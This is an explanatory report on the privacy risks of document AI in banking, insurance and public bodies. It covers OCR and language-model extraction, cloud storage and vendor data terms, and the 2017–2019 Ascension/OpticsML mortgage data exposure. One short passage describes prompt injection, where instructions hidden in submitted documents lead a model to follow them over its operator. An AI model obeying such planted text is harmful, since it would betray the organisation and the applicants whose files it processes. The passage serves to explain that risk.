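# Privacy risks of document AI in finance, insurance and public administration

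## What document AI reads and where the pages go

Document AI is software that converts scanned or digital documents into text, then extracts fields such as an income figure or a policy number, sorts pages by type, answers questions about them or summarises them. Vendors also sell it as intelligent document processing. Its oldest part, optical character recognition (OCR), turns an image of text into machine-readable characters with their positions on the page. Banks use document AI on loan applications and identity checks, insurers on claims, and public bodies on tax papers and letters from citizens. All of them still receive much of their information as paper, phone photographs or PDF files with no fixed layout, and typing it in by hand is slow.

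Many banks, insurers and public agencies rent document AI software instead of running it themselves. *AI Possible Risks & Mitigations*, Isabel Barberá's 2023 report on optical character recognition (OCR) for the European Data Protection Board, found that most vendors offered OCR as a cloud service and that most customers seemed to prefer this because it is easy to connect and quick to start. Papers that a person hands to a bank or a benefits office therefore often go to a company that person has never dealt with. The information exposed depends on what the papers contain and what copies the software leaves behind.

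### One page through the pipeline

Fullerton Health administers medical claims in nine Asian and Pacific markets. *A Hybrid Architecture for Multi-Stage Claim Document Understanding* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's live system, which handles tens of thousands of claims a week from Singapore and Vietnam. A claimant might photograph a medical report and upload it through the company's app. The software splits any PDF into page images and shrinks the large ones. An OCR engine then finds the text on each page and, for each piece of text, outputs the characters, a confidence score and the coordinates of the box around them.

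The coordinates matter because a number on a form means little without its position. A figure of 1,650 could be a salary, a deduction or a reference number, and only the label beside it or the heading above it shows which.

Next, the software has to identify the type of page. Cheng and colleagues first used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to classify pages directly, but it was right only about 70 per cent of the time. They had more success when the model copied out the form's title. Rules then map the title to a document type, and an older statistical classifier handles the pages that the rules cannot place. The type determines which fields the system looks for. For a medical report, these are the diagnosis, the provider, the doctor's name and the admission date. The system sends the page and a prompt listing the fields to the vision-language model, which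 returns the values in a structured format. Finally, it replaces doubtful hospital names with the closest match from a reference list. The pipeline extracted about 87 per cent of fields correctly from 4,200 documents, about 30 per cent of which were handwritten.

Other systems handle extraction differently. *GutenOCR* (2026) sorts document models into two families. Models in the first family take OCR output as input. One widely used example is LayoutLMv3, which *PrIeD-KIE* (2023) describes in detail. It represents each word as a list of numbers, adds a second list computed from the corners of the word's box, and feeds both into one network along with 196 small squares cut from the page image. From many examples, the network learns that the amount to the right of "net pay" belongs to that label. Models in the second family skip OCR and produce text or fields directly from pixels. The older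 multi-step designs are still widely used, often with a language model in place of the separate recognition tools, according to *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026).

None of these steps is exact. Barberá puts the accuracy of OCR on clear print at 95 to 99 per cent of characters or words. Accuracy is lower for whole fields in long or crowded documents. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) tested tools on documents from the identity and background checks that banks run on customers. The best combination got 97 per cent of payslip fields right but only 84 per cent of those in financial statements. Organisations therefore have people check the output near the end of the process. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a project on reading Malaysian firms' bank statements for credit scoring, needed precise word coordinates because bank officers have to check each extracted figure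 against the page before anyone uses it.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a human review step as an addition to Textract, its document-reading service. AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Textract* describes the conditions a customer can set for review: a field is missing, its confidence score falls within a chosen range, or the document belongs to a random sample. When a page meets a condition, the service sends it to one or more workers and saves their results to cloud storage. The workers may be the customer's own employees, an outside vendor's staff or crowd workers, although AWS offers crowd workers only for data that are neither confidential nor personal. A privacy assessment of document AI therefore has to cover the people who see the pages as well as the software.

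Review also catches fewer errors than it seems to. Barberá points out that a confidence score measures the software's certainty, and that a system with errors in its training data can misread the same character every time and still assign a high score. Reviewers don't see these mistakes because the scores are above the threshold for review.

The corrected values finally go into a business system, such as a claims database or a loan platform. By then the page may exist as the original photograph, a resized image, a transcript with coordinates, a set of extracted fields and a saved review task, although the insurer needed only the fields.

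### What the files hold

**Loan files.** A mortgage application contains most of a household's financial information. In *LAVA*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a checking system at BMO Financial Group, a Canadian bank, on about 1,000 scans from real mortgage applications, including tax forms, bank and investment statements and legal agreements. The system checks, for example, whether the applicant's social insurance number appears on the employer's annual tax slip, whether the earnings on a payslip add up to the stated total, and whether the employee's unemployment insurance payments follow the tax agency's rules. Banks also run OCR on passports, identity cards and driving licences when they open accounts.

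Bank statements are the most revealing of these documents, because they record what people do as well as how much money they have. According to an article published by Mondaq, a legal news service, certain purchases may disclose a person's sex life or sexual orientation, and many small transactions together reveal patterns of behaviour.

**Insurance claims.** Cheng and colleagues list 30 types of document submitted with claims in Singapore and Vietnam. Most are medical: hospital discharge summaries, X-ray and laboratory reports, prescriptions, surgery certificates, and histology reports, which describe tissue examined under a microscope and often concern cancer. The list also includes accident reports, vehicle registrations, birth certificates, driving licences and national identity cards. An itemised hospital bill can itself reveal a patient's illness because it names the drugs and procedures.

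Public bodies hold tax returns and standard forms, but much of what they receive is free text. A claimant who writes to a benefits office may describe an illness, a separation or a debt in as much detail as seems likely to help. A care record contains visiting staff's notes on someone's home, family and state of mind. Barberá counts people who use social services among the vulnerable groups whose data need special protection, along with children, patients and asylum seekers. Her worked example is court filings that contain criminal, health and financial details. People who use social services also have less choice than a bank's customers, because a claimant who distrusts how the benefits office handles documents cannot go to another office, as a loan applicant can go to another lender.

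### Why a page exposes more than a database row

Unlike a database, whose designer chooses the columns in advance, a letter or bank statement can contain information that nobody planned to collect. Fullerton Health's example invoice settings specify the provider, date and total amount, but a medical invoice usually also includes the patient's name and a list of treatments. OCR transcribes all of it, because the software has to read the text before it can identify the relevant parts.

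Details that nobody requested can also reach the final output. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven systems at John Hancock, an American insurer, on 750 synthetic cheques, asking each system for a single date per cheque. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, returned 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones, because it tended to output every string on the cheque that looked like a date. On a real medical report, the same behaviour could copy a date of birth or the date of an earlier operation into a field meant for something else.

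Deleting the obvious identifiers from a document does not always make it anonymous. Tito, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering* that an invoice's logo, layout and colour scheme can reveal its issuer, as can the name and address. Removing the name may therefore make a transcript safe but leave the page image identifiable, and a model trained on such pages can retain the details.

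Documents also describe people who never dealt with the bank or insurer. A bank statement can name a friend who repaid a loan or a relative who receives money every month, and a birth certificate names the parents. European payments law calls such information "silent party data", which Elvinger Hoss' *PSD2 not incompatible with the GDPR but attention required*, a law firm's briefing, defines as data about someone with no direct contract with the service provider. Under European regulators' guidance, according to Timelex's *EDPB clarifies interplay between GDPR and PSD2*, a company must weigh its own interest in the data against the interests of these third parties, and may use the data for a new purpose only when a law requires it. Asking these people for consent is not feasible, since the company has no relationship with them. The guidance covers payment services and not lending, but the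 same names appear on the statement when an applicant attaches it to a mortgage form.

Once software has read a document, anyone with access can search and copy it. Finding every file that mentions a certain illness would take weeks in a room of cabinets, but it takes seconds with a text index. An intruder can also copy the whole archive without removing anything, while a thief could carry away only so many boxes of paper. Search can also protect people. European law lets them ask an organisation to correct or erase their data, and as Barberá notes, the organisation can comply only if it can find the data. A name that OCR has misspelled may stay in the archive after the organisation believes it has deleted everything.

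### Three hosting arrangements and three ways to store a page

Barberá's report on OCR gives the clearest account of where pages go. The EDPB, which brings together the privacy regulators of the European Union's member states, commissioned it from her as an outside expert. The request came from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. According to the EDPB's *AI Risks* project page, the report is meant to help organisations assess their risks and regulators check those assessments. The views are Barberá's own and do not bind the board.

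In the arrangement Barberá found most common, OCR runs in the vendor's cloud. The customer's system sends each page over the internet, the vendor's computers extract the data, and the results come back the same way. The vendor may also use the pages or results to retrain its model. She writes that vendors usually inform customers and obtain their consent first, but advises customers to verify this.

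A customer can instead install a vendor's software on its own servers, and in principle the pages then stay there. Some products are hybrids that still send part of the work, such as a step that needs heavy computation, to the vendor, so a customer has to study the product's architecture before relying on the label "on-premises". Barberá found in 2023 that vendors rarely offered on-premises installation.

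An organisation with enough expertise can also build its own system from freely available components such as Tesseract, an open OCR engine. No OCR vendor then receives the pages, but they may still leave the building if the organisation rents cloud servers or storage for the system.

Wherever the software runs, it has to hold the page somewhere while it works. Barberá distinguishes three modes of storage:

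| Storage mode | What happens to the page | Barberá's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Stays in memory during extraction; the vendor keeps nothing after returning the result | Lowest |
| Cache | Stays available for other processes; the time depends on the cache's capacity and settings | Low, but higher than a buffer |
| Persistent storage | Goes into a database or file store for later use and survives a restart | Highest |

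The risk rises along this scale mainly because the copies last longer, which gives intruders more chances to steal them and vendors more chances to use them for another purpose. It also becomes more likely that someone keeps a copy beyond the period the law allows. Where a copy is stored also matters. A cache may sit outside the extraction process and even in a different location, and any program or employee with the right credentials can open a database. Barberá wrote in 2023 that cloud vendors usually deleted pages automatically after 24 or at most 48 hours, though actual periods vary between services. The customer's own copies deserve the same scrutiny, since an on-premises system without deletion rules accumulates pages just as a vendor's database does.

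### What language models changed

Barberá's analysis describes the technology of August 2023, when document systems mostly relied on templates or on models trained for particular kinds of form. Since then, general language models that can process images have come to do much of the extraction. An organisation can now describe the fields it wants in a sentence, and the model can extract them from a page layout it has not seen before. BMO's checking system, for example, combined tools from several suppliers, including Amazon's Textract to read the page and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to check it against the bank's rules.

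Traditional OCR confuses an "l" with a "1", and the result often looks wrong, whereas a language model can produce a plausible value that appears nowhere on the page. Shu and colleagues give the example of a payslip whose deductions add up to 7,733.44 although the printed total is 7,633.44. The faulty output changes one deduction from 660.50 to 560.50, so the sum matches the printed total and the check passes. In a second example, the start date of the pay period is missing and the output gives the payment date instead. Such mistakes are worse for the person concerned than a garbled character, because a reviewer has little reason to question a tidy record. The confidence score may not help either. In Fullerton Health's pipeline, it comes from the OCR engine and measures how well the engine recognised the characters, not whether the language model chose or invented the value.

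Where the data goes has also changed. Barberá's later report, *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), describes what happens to data when a customer uses a language model as a cloud service. The provider may log the input and response to find faults, and may add both to a training set, often after filtering and anonymisation, which can fail. Accumulated logs can reveal patterns about a person that no single page shows. The provider may also depend on other companies for computing or tools. The OCR services in her first report could, in the best case, delete a page as soon as they had returned its text, but a language-model provider has more reasons to keep it.

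Language models also introduced prompt injection, an attack with no counterpart in plain OCR. Someone hides instructions in the input so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. Barberá found no foolproof defence in March 2025. Document pipelines are exposed to this attack because they process whatever applicants, claimants and strangers send.

Small open models, however, have made it easier for organisations to run a capable system on their own machines, which used to demand expertise that few had. Cheng and colleagues chose a compact model that fits on a single graphics processor because the sensitivity of health data ruled out many stronger external models. *PaddleOCR-VL* (2025) presents a document model that outperforms older multi-step systems with only 0.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

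Patel and colleagues compared a small open model directly with commercial services. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has three billion parameters, on about 3,000 synthetic cheques. It reached an F1 score of 0.983, where 1 means that a system found every correct value and added no false ones. The best commercial model in the test, GPT-5, scored 0.928. The comparison favours the small model because it was trained on the task and the commercial models were not, and newer commercial models have since appeared. The training also made the small model unreliable on unfamiliar cheques. On 400 Indian-style cheques, its score fell to 0.593 and it gave the same date every time. However, an insurer or bank that processes thousands of copies of a form it designed itself no longer needs to send the pages to an outside company to get good accuracy.

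### The legal terms, on one loan file

Suppose a bank in the European Union sends a mortgage application to a cloud document service. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the bank is the controller because it decides why and how to process the file. The cloud company is a processor because it handles the file on the bank's behalf and under its instructions, and a contract must set out what it may do. If the cloud company hires another firm for part of the work, such as running the language model, that firm is a sub-processor. The applicant usually knows about the bank but not the cloud company or the sub-processor.

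Nearly everything in the file is personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Finance Latvia (2021), the Latvian banking association, gives examples from its members' business: names, addresses, account numbers, payments and turnover, as well as judgements such as a credit rating or membership of a risk group. The definition also covers people other than the applicant, such as a landlord whose name appears beside the monthly rent.

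Some of the file may be special category data, a narrower class with extra protection that covers health, ethnicity, religion, sexuality and similar matters. Income and debts are not in this class, but a bank statement can still reveal special category data through payments to a fertility clinic or a church, even if the bank never asked about health or religion. The word "sensitive" causes confusion because it often covers more than the legal class. Barberá includes financial data, location data and unique identifiers among the sensitive data that should raise concern in a risk assessment, whatever their legal category.

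Before processing starts, the bank has to assess whether it is likely to put people at high risk. If so, the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned and the measures to reduce those risks. Barberá's warning signs include sensitive data, large volumes, and results that affect someone's access to a financial product, all of which apply to a mortgage service. Her 2025 guidance on language models supplements a DPIA but does not replace it.

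In Barberá's worked example of such an analysis, an organisation wants to digitise court filings with a cloud OCR service. For each risk, she estimates how likely it is and how severe the harm would be, then reads the overall level from a grid. She rates the likelihood of a data breach as "low" because the vendors under review encrypt their data and control access. But she rates the harm as "very significant", so the grid gives a "very high" risk. She examines six risks and rates three as very high and three as high. After measures such as encryption, deletion schedules and pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes whose key the organisation keeps separately, she rates four as low and two as low or possibly medium.

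Her grid does not quite support that last step. It rates every "very significant" harm as a very high risk, even at the lowest likelihood, so better security at the vendor cannot lower the rating unless the harm also becomes less severe. The bank therefore has to limit what the pages disclose to anyone who obtains them, as well as choose a careful cloud service.

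## A mortgage archive left open by a text-recognition contractor

In February 2017, Ascension Data & Analytics, a Texas company that analyses mortgages, hired a New York start-up called OpticsML to run OCR on borrowers' documents. OpticsML stored the results in the cloud without a password, and for a year anyone on the internet could read them. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, later charged Ascension with breaking the federal rule on protecting financial customers' information. Ascension settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

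According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Ascension Data & Analytics, LLC*, the documents related to about 37,000 mortgages and 60,593 people. They included loan applications and tax returns, with names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers, account numbers, driving licence numbers and credit files. Some of these people were borrowers' relatives or other non-borrowers whose details appeared in an application.

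The papers had already passed through several companies before they reached OpticsML. National Mortgage News' *24 million mortgage documents exposed in data security lapse* lists Wells Fargo, Capital One and CitiFinancial, a defunct arm of Citigroup, among the institutions whose papers were in the archive. Some of the papers dated from 2008. Ascension worked for its sister companies, including Rocktop Partners, a private equity fund that buys defective mortgages, such as those with disputed titles. A person who had borrowed from CitiFinancial years earlier had no reason to know of Rocktop, Ascension or OpticsML.

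OpticsML kept the contents of the papers on a cloud server and in a separate cloud storage location, and misconfigured both. From January 2018 to about January 2019, anyone with the internet address of either one could view or download the data. About 52 unauthorised IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) accessed the server or storage location. Most were outside the United States, including some in Russia and China. The complaint does not identify the people behind these addresses or describe what they took. Since an address may belong to a thief, a researcher or an automatic scanner, the figure is evidence of access but not of fraud.

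### Why the press counted 24 million

In *Document Management Company Left Credit Reports Online*, the security researcher Bob Diachenko describes finding the server on 10 January 2019 with a public search engine for internet-connected machines. The server held 51 gigabytes of text in 24,349,524 records. He first alerted Citi, whose name appeared throughout the text, and the server went offline on 15 January. Citi told TechCrunch, a news site that helped him investigate, that the data seemed to come from a company that had bought the loans.

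Diachenko had explained that each record was only part of a document, and one data field showed whether a record was a starting page, but headlines reported 24 million mortgage documents. Dividing the total number of records by the FTC's figures gives about 658 records per mortgage, or 402 per person. A mortgage file with its application, tax returns, agreements and years of letters can run to hundreds of pages, so the record count is compatible with the FTC's figures, and duplicates may have added to it. The FTC's count of 60,593 people is the better measure of how many people the exposure affected.

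Early reports also underestimated how long the data had been open. National Mortgage News reported the researchers' estimate of at least two weeks, but the FTC later put it at a year.

After Ascension blamed OpticsML, Diachenko kept looking and found a second store, an Amazon S3 storage area that was also open to the public. According to SC Magazine's *Double exposure*, it contained 21 files with 23,000 pages of the original documents. HousingWire's *Massive data breach involving millions of mortgage documents just got much worse* reports that these documents included mortgage applications and tax forms.

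### What OCR added to the harm

OCR created a text copy of the archive, and far more of that copy was exposed than of the originals. If each text record held one page, the 23,000 exposed scanned pages equalled about 0.1 per cent of the exposed text. Even if each record held much less than a page, the text covered many more documents than the scans did.

The text was also easier to exploit than the scans, because it had already been through OCR and was stored in Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections. HousingWire described the converted files as "not easily readable". A person would struggle to follow a form without its layout, but a program would have little trouble finding nine-digit numbers in the pattern of a Social Security number. Diachenko thought the data would let criminals steal identities, take out loans and file false tax returns.

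Each record also included a client number, a document name and a web address for retrieving the document. Diachenko used the address to trace the archive to Ascension, and anyone else who found the archive could have used the same details to identify whose files these were.

### The contractor nobody checked

The FTC accused Ascension of failing to oversee its contractors. The company's written policy on vendor risk, in place since at least July 2016, recommended steps such as having contractors fill in a security questionnaire and hand over their security policies. Ascension took none of these steps before it sent the mortgage papers to OpticsML.

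Its contracts were also weak. They called for the protection of customers' private data under "all the provisions of the Gramm-Leach-Bailey Act" (a misspelling of Gramm-Leach-Bliley) and barred either party from disclosing it without written consent. The more serious problem was that the clause did not mention passwords, encryption or any other specific safeguard, and did not make clear that contractors had to follow the FTC's security rule under the Act. A contractor could read it as a promise not to share the files deliberately, and believe it was keeping that promise while the server was left open.

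In its other charge, the FTC alleged that Ascension had made no adequate risk assessment before September 2017, although its policy required a quantitative one for every contractor. Another company in the group arranged for outside specialists to assess the group's technology in September 2017 and October 2018, but they looked at only a few of Ascension's contractors, not including OpticsML. By the October 2018 assessment, the server had been open for about nine months.

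### The order and the dissent

The FTC announced the settlement in December 2020 and made it final a year later. The order, published in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, requires Ascension to run a written data security programme. Before a contractor receives customer information, it must document its security practices and describe how and where it will keep the data. A contractor that stores the data on its own networks must also scan its systems for vulnerabilities and have them tested by simulated attack at least once a year. Ascension has to reassess each contractor every year. These duties apply to all contractors except those that receive only names or property addresses.

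An independent assessor must examine Ascension's programme every two years for ten years, and a senior manager must certify compliance annually. Ascension must also report a breach to the FTC within ten days of notifying any other government body. According to the FTC's *Ascension Data & Analytics, LLC; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), the order generally lasts 20 years. Ascension paid no penalty and the borrowers received no compensation, although the FTC warned in a press release that each violation of a final order could cost up to $43,280.

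Commissioner Rohit Chopra voted against the settlement, arguing in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2020) that it bound the wrong company. Ascension's president was also a managing director of Rocktop, the two companies shared an office floor, and Rocktop appeared to manage more than $7 billion of mortgages. The owners could close Ascension and give the same people the same work in a new company that the order did not cover.

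Chopra also wanted the FTC to charge Ascension with an unfair business practice, as it had done in 2014 with GMR Transcription Services, a small company whose contractor had stored sensitive files in plain text. In that case the FTC had also charged the owners. He thought the FTC was treating small firms more harshly than investment funds. Finally, he objected that the settlement neither helped the victims nor deterred others. He conceded that the FTC had no power to fine companies for a first offence of this kind, but state authorities could seek both penalties and compensation, and the FTC could have invited them to join the case.

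Commissioner Noah Phillips replied in a statement that the FTC published with its analysis. He found no facts to justify holding Rocktop liable for Ascension's failure, and thought that an investment firm supervised by the securities regulator was unlikely to dissolve an affiliate just to escape duties about vendors. GMR was not a financial company, so the FTC could not have used the financial security rule against it, and charging Ascension with unfairness would not have changed the remedy. Phillips makes the stronger argument about the charges, but he did not answer the proposal to bring in the states.

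The two companies also fought over who should pay for the breach. Ascension ended the contract and went to arbitration to recover its costs from OpticsML, whose legal name is PairPrep. *District Courts May Not "Look Through" Applications to Modify, Confirm, or Vacate*, a case note by the law firm Carlton Fields, reports that OpticsML made counterclaims and that the arbitrators awarded money to OpticsML instead. The appeal court held in *Ascension Data & Analytics v. Pairprep* (Wiener, 2024) that federal courts lacked jurisdiction to set the award aside. The award shows that a client may be unable to recover the cost of a breach from its contractor, but it does not clear OpticsML of blame for the exposure, because the dispute also concerned the quality of the extracted data. Rocktop Partners and Ascension brought the appeal together, which is consistent with Chopra's description of the companies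 as close but does not support his prediction that they would evade the order.

### The Safeguards Rule then and now

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act is the main American law on the privacy and security of financial customers' information. The FTC's Safeguards Rule, issued under the act, took effect in 2003 and requires financial institutions to maintain a written security programme. Banks answer to their own regulators, but the rule applies to many companies that do not look like financial institutions. It covered Ascension because the company processed financial data and provided advisory and settlement services, even though the borrowers were other companies' customers.

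When OpticsML left the server open, the rule named few particular measures. The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2018) asked for safeguards appropriate to a company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. The FTC rewrote the rule in December 2021, in the same month as the final order against Ascension. The text now in force, which eCFR's *§ 314.4 Elements* gives as of August 2026, is much more specific:

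| Subject | Rule in 2018 | Rule in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identify foreseeable risks and judge the safeguards against them | The same, but in writing, with set criteria and periodic repeats |
| Contractors | Select and retain capable ones; require safeguards by contract | The same, plus periodic assessment of each according to its risk |
| Access | No named measure | Only authorised users, and only the data they need; multi-factor authentication or an approved equivalent |
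| Encryption | No named measure | In storage and in transit over external networks, or an approved alternative where this is infeasible |
| Testing | Regular testing or monitoring | Continuous monitoring, or yearly simulated attacks and a vulnerability assessment every six months |
| Deletion | No named deadline | Within two years of the last use for the customer, with broad exceptions |
| Notice to the FTC | None | Within 30 days of discovering a breach that involves at least 500 people |

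Much of the rewritten Safeguards Rule took effect on 10 January 2022, but the encryption duty dates from 9 June 2023, according to *GLBA Safeguards Rule*, a guide by the security company Keyfactor. The FTC later added a duty to report breaches, which applies from 13 May 2024 and covers unencrypted customer information that someone acquires without authorisation (FTC, *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information*, 2023). The FTC first proposed a threshold of 1,000 people but lowered this to 500 in the final version (Covington, *FTC Finalizes New Notification Requirement for GLBA Safeguards Rule*, 2023). The rule presumes acquisition wherever there was unauthorised access, and the FTC publishes the notices (Greenberg Traurig, *FTC Updates Safeguards Rule with Data Breach Notification Requirement*, 2023).

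### Testing the present rule on the case

The present rule lists more duties and would have made Ascension's failures easier to prove, but it would probably not have prevented the exposure, because Ascension had ignored both the duty it already had to oversee contractors and its own policy.

Periodic assessment of contractors is the most useful change for a company that does follow the rule. OpticsML's data became public about eleven months after Ascension hired it, so a questionnaire in February 2017 might have found nothing wrong, but a later check could have found the open server. The rule does not define "periodically", however, and a mistake could still go unnoticed for months between yearly reviews. The order against Ascension is stricter because it sets a yearly minimum and requires contractors to test their own networks.

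The encryption duty would have helped less than it seems to. It applies to information "held or transmitted by you", meaning the financial institution, so it would have covered OpticsML's copy mainly through the contract. Ordinary disk encryption protects data if someone steals the disk, but a running server decrypts the data for every request it accepts. If OpticsML had encrypted its disks but still required no password, any visitor could have read the text. Encryption would have stopped strangers only if the server or storage had not decrypted the data for them, and a working login would also have stopped them.

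The deletion deadline would not have helped much either, because less than two years passed between the contract and the shutdown. The breach would clearly have met the threshold for reporting, since it involved unencrypted records on 60,593 people and dozens of unauthorised visits. But the 30 days to report start only when the company, or an employee or agent, learns of the breach, which here happened after an outsider had found the server. The notice would have put the case on a public register sooner, but by then the files had already been open for a year.

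### What the cloud caused and what misconfiguration caused

The files became public because someone set the permissions wrongly. PYMNTS's *Ascension Leak Of 24M+ Loan Data Is Reexposed* reports that Diachenko was surprised to find the Amazon storage open, since Amazon keeps such storage private by default and someone must have changed the setting. The complaint does not explain how OpticsML misconfigured the other server. Correct settings on both would have kept strangers from reaching the files, even in the same cloud. Nobody had to break in to reach them, unlike the intruders who later breached Conduent, a claims and mail processor.

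The cloud made the mistake more serious because a missing password on an internet-facing server exposes files to everyone online, not just to people on an office network. An obscure address offers little protection, since search engines such as Shodan and Censys catalogue exposed machines. Similar mistakes were common at the time. Gizmodo's *Millions of Financial Records Leaked* counted this as at least the third exposure from a misconfigured Elasticsearch server reported in three days. UpGuard's *Credit Crunch* describes credit files that the National Credit Federation had left in a public Amazon storage area in 2017. Criminals look for such data, and ProPublica's *Identity Theft Surged During the Pandemic* describes a data thief whose material included databases that companies had left online with little or no security.

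A company can make the same mistake without a cloud contractor. In May 2019, KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reported that First American, an American property title insurer, had exposed about 885 million files through its own website. Anyone with a link to one document could open others without logging in by changing a digit in the address. Many of the files recorded payments by home buyers and sellers and included bank account numbers. Moving Ascension's archive to the company's own server would therefore not have made it safe unless someone had also checked who could open the files.

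Outsourcing was a separate cause. OpticsML could have made a similar error on its own hardware, and Ascension would have been just as unlikely to notice, because it had never asked how OpticsML stored the files. The amount of data at risk depended on another decision, to keep the text after extraction. If OpticsML had returned each batch to Ascension and deleted its copy, the wrong settings would have exposed only the batch in progress.

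## What three cloud document services do with the files they receive

Amazon Textract, Microsoft's Azure Document Intelligence and Google Document AI are cloud services that read documents, and all three companies publish what happens to the files customers send. By default, Amazon may use the files to improve its AI, while Google's contract bars it from training models on them without the customer's permission. Microsoft's current product page does not mention training.

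Each company explains its service in ordinary language on product pages, mainly AWS's *Amazon Textract FAQs*, a Microsoft page on privacy in Document Intelligence, and Google Cloud's *Document AI security and compliance*. The binding terms are in the customer contract, and they sometimes differ from the product pages. The table gives the position in 2026. In it, "region" means a group of data centres in one area, such as Frankfurt or northern Virginia.

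| | Amazon Textract | Azure Document Intelligence | Google Document AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider stores | Files and extracted content | Files and results | Batch files; for immediate requests, nothing on disk |
| How long | No limit in the FAQ for the basic service; up to 30 days for abuse detection in the generative feature | Results for 24 hours, unless the customer deletes them sooner | Usually until the batch job ends; one day at most |
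| Where | The customer's region, and possibly others | The customer's region, in storage that customers share | The chosen location, for services on Google's data residency list |
| Who can see it | AWS staff only at the customer's request, against fraud and abuse, or under legal duty | Other customers have no access; the page does not cover staff | Support staff if the customer approves; subcontractors where the service needs them |
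| Use to improve the provider's models | Yes, unless the customer opts out | Not mentioned in May 2026; ruled out in July 2025 | Not without the customer's permission or instruction |

### Amazon's default and the opt-out

Textract comes in two versions. Textract Core reads text, forms and tables. Textract Insights adds generative AI, which splits a mixed packet into separate documents and extracts whatever fields the customer describes. For both versions, AWS may store and use the files to run the service and to improve Textract and Amazon's other AI technologies. AWS's *AI services opt-out policies* says this improvement can mean fixing faults, evaluating performance, debugging or training models.

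The binding Service Terms, which AWS (2026) updated on 11 May, are narrower than the FAQ. They let AWS use any content to improve Textract and its underlying technologies, but only non-personal data to improve other AI products. Almost every page of a loan file contains personal data, so this limit should prevent AWS from using most of the file to improve those other products, but the terms do not explain how AWS separates personal from other content.

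AWS exempts some services from this default, including one that processes medical text and one that processes medical speech. Textract is not exempt, even when an insurer uses it to read a hospital report.

By default, AWS may also store content in another region to improve its services, and the clause does not require that region to be in the same country or continent. A bank that chose Frankfurt to keep its files in the European Union must therefore also opt out.

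The clause begins "You agree and instruct". A processor needs its customer's instructions, so this wording makes accepting the standard terms an instruction to use the files for service improvement. Under the same terms, the customer confirms that it has given people all necessary privacy notices and obtained any necessary consent. A bank gives AWS this assurance about its mortgage applicants even if it has never looked at the setting. The customer must also tell AWS when the law requires deletion of stored content.

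To opt out, a customer attaches a policy through AWS Organizations, a tool for managing a company's cloud accounts together. The policy can cover one AI service or all of them. AWS then deletes the copies it had kept for service improvement, but not content it needs to provide the service. Customers can also opt out with a few clicks in the account settings. However, according to AWS's *Opt out of use of your content for service improvement*, only a project's owner can use this option, and in August 2026 AWS was still releasing it to a limited number of customers.

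The people who know what is in a mortgage file rarely administer the cloud account, so the privacy team has to ask the administrators to opt out and then check that they did. If a contractor runs Textract in its own account, the bank cannot change the setting and has to require the opt-out by contract. Ascension's agreement with OpticsML, which did not even mention passwords, would not have covered the opt-out.

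AWS's *Amazon Textract*, a description written for the British government's purchasing catalogue in January 2026, states that Textract does not store documents unless customers explicitly ask it to. This contradicts both the FAQ and the Service Terms. A council or other public buyer that relied on the catalogue would see no reason to opt out.

Contract terms also change. *Customer may opt out of AI Service Content usage*, a record from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, lists three revisions of the AWS terms between 30 July and 18 August 2026. The terms still included the opt-out clause on 2 October. AWS issued another version dated 13 October, and its FAQ still described the opt-out in November.

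### Microsoft's 24 hours

The customer's software submits a document to Azure Document Intelligence, checks whether the analysis has finished and then collects the results, so Microsoft has to store them in the meantime. Microsoft encrypts the file and the results and stores both in the region where the customer set up the service. It keeps the results for 24 hours after the analysis finishes, unless the customer's software is programmed to delete them once it has collected them.

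All customers in a region share this temporary storage, so two banks' files may sit on the same equipment. Microsoft separates customers logically, meaning that software checks the customer's subscription and access key before it releases a result. A fault in that software could expose one bank's results to another, and anyone who stole a bank's key within the 24 hours might be able to collect its results.

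In July 2025, Microsoft stated on its page that the service deleted inputs and results within 24 hours and that they were "not used for any other purpose". By May 2026, it gave the 24-hour period only for results, described storage of the input as temporary, and no longer ruled out other uses. This change does not show that Microsoft started training on customers' files. According to an answer to LSB's *Azure Document Intelligence* (2024), a question on Microsoft's support forum, the company does not use customer data for its ready-made document models. But a forum answer from 2024 is weak evidence for a bank that has to explain its processing today.

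The bank can find the data protection terms in its contract. Microsoft's Data Protection Addendum covers Azure services once they are generally available, according to a moderator's forum reply to Røstenskar (2026), but generally doesn't fully cover preview versions. AWS tells customers not to process sensitive data with previews unless it has told them otherwise. Google Cloud normally applies no data processing terms to previews and advises against using them for personal data. A team that tests a preview extraction feature on real insurance claims may lose protections that apply to the rest of the service.

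### Google's memory and one-day limit

Whether Google Cloud stores a document depends on how the customer sends it. With an immediate request, the customer waits for the answer while Google processes the document in memory, without writing it to disk. This is the buffer mode that Barberá rated as the least risky. With a batch request, Google has to store the file while the job runs. It usually deletes the file as soon as the job ends, or automatically within one day if the job fails. Google temporarily logs details of both kinds of request, such as their time and size.

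Google's product page states that Google never uses customer data to train its Document AI models. In the service terms, Google Cloud makes a broader commitment not to train or fine-tune any AI model on customer data "without Customer's prior permission or instruction", though this means a customer can waive the protection. The product page refers to section 17 of the terms, but the restriction has been in section 18 since Google renumbered them in February 2026.

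Google's location terms are also more specific than Amazon's. For services on its data residency list, Google stores data only in the region or group of regions that the customer selects, but it may copy the data to other regions in the same country or countries for purposes such as backup, debugging and support. It may also use outside vendors, under confidentiality agreements, to store or transmit the data.

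### A 40-page mortgage packet

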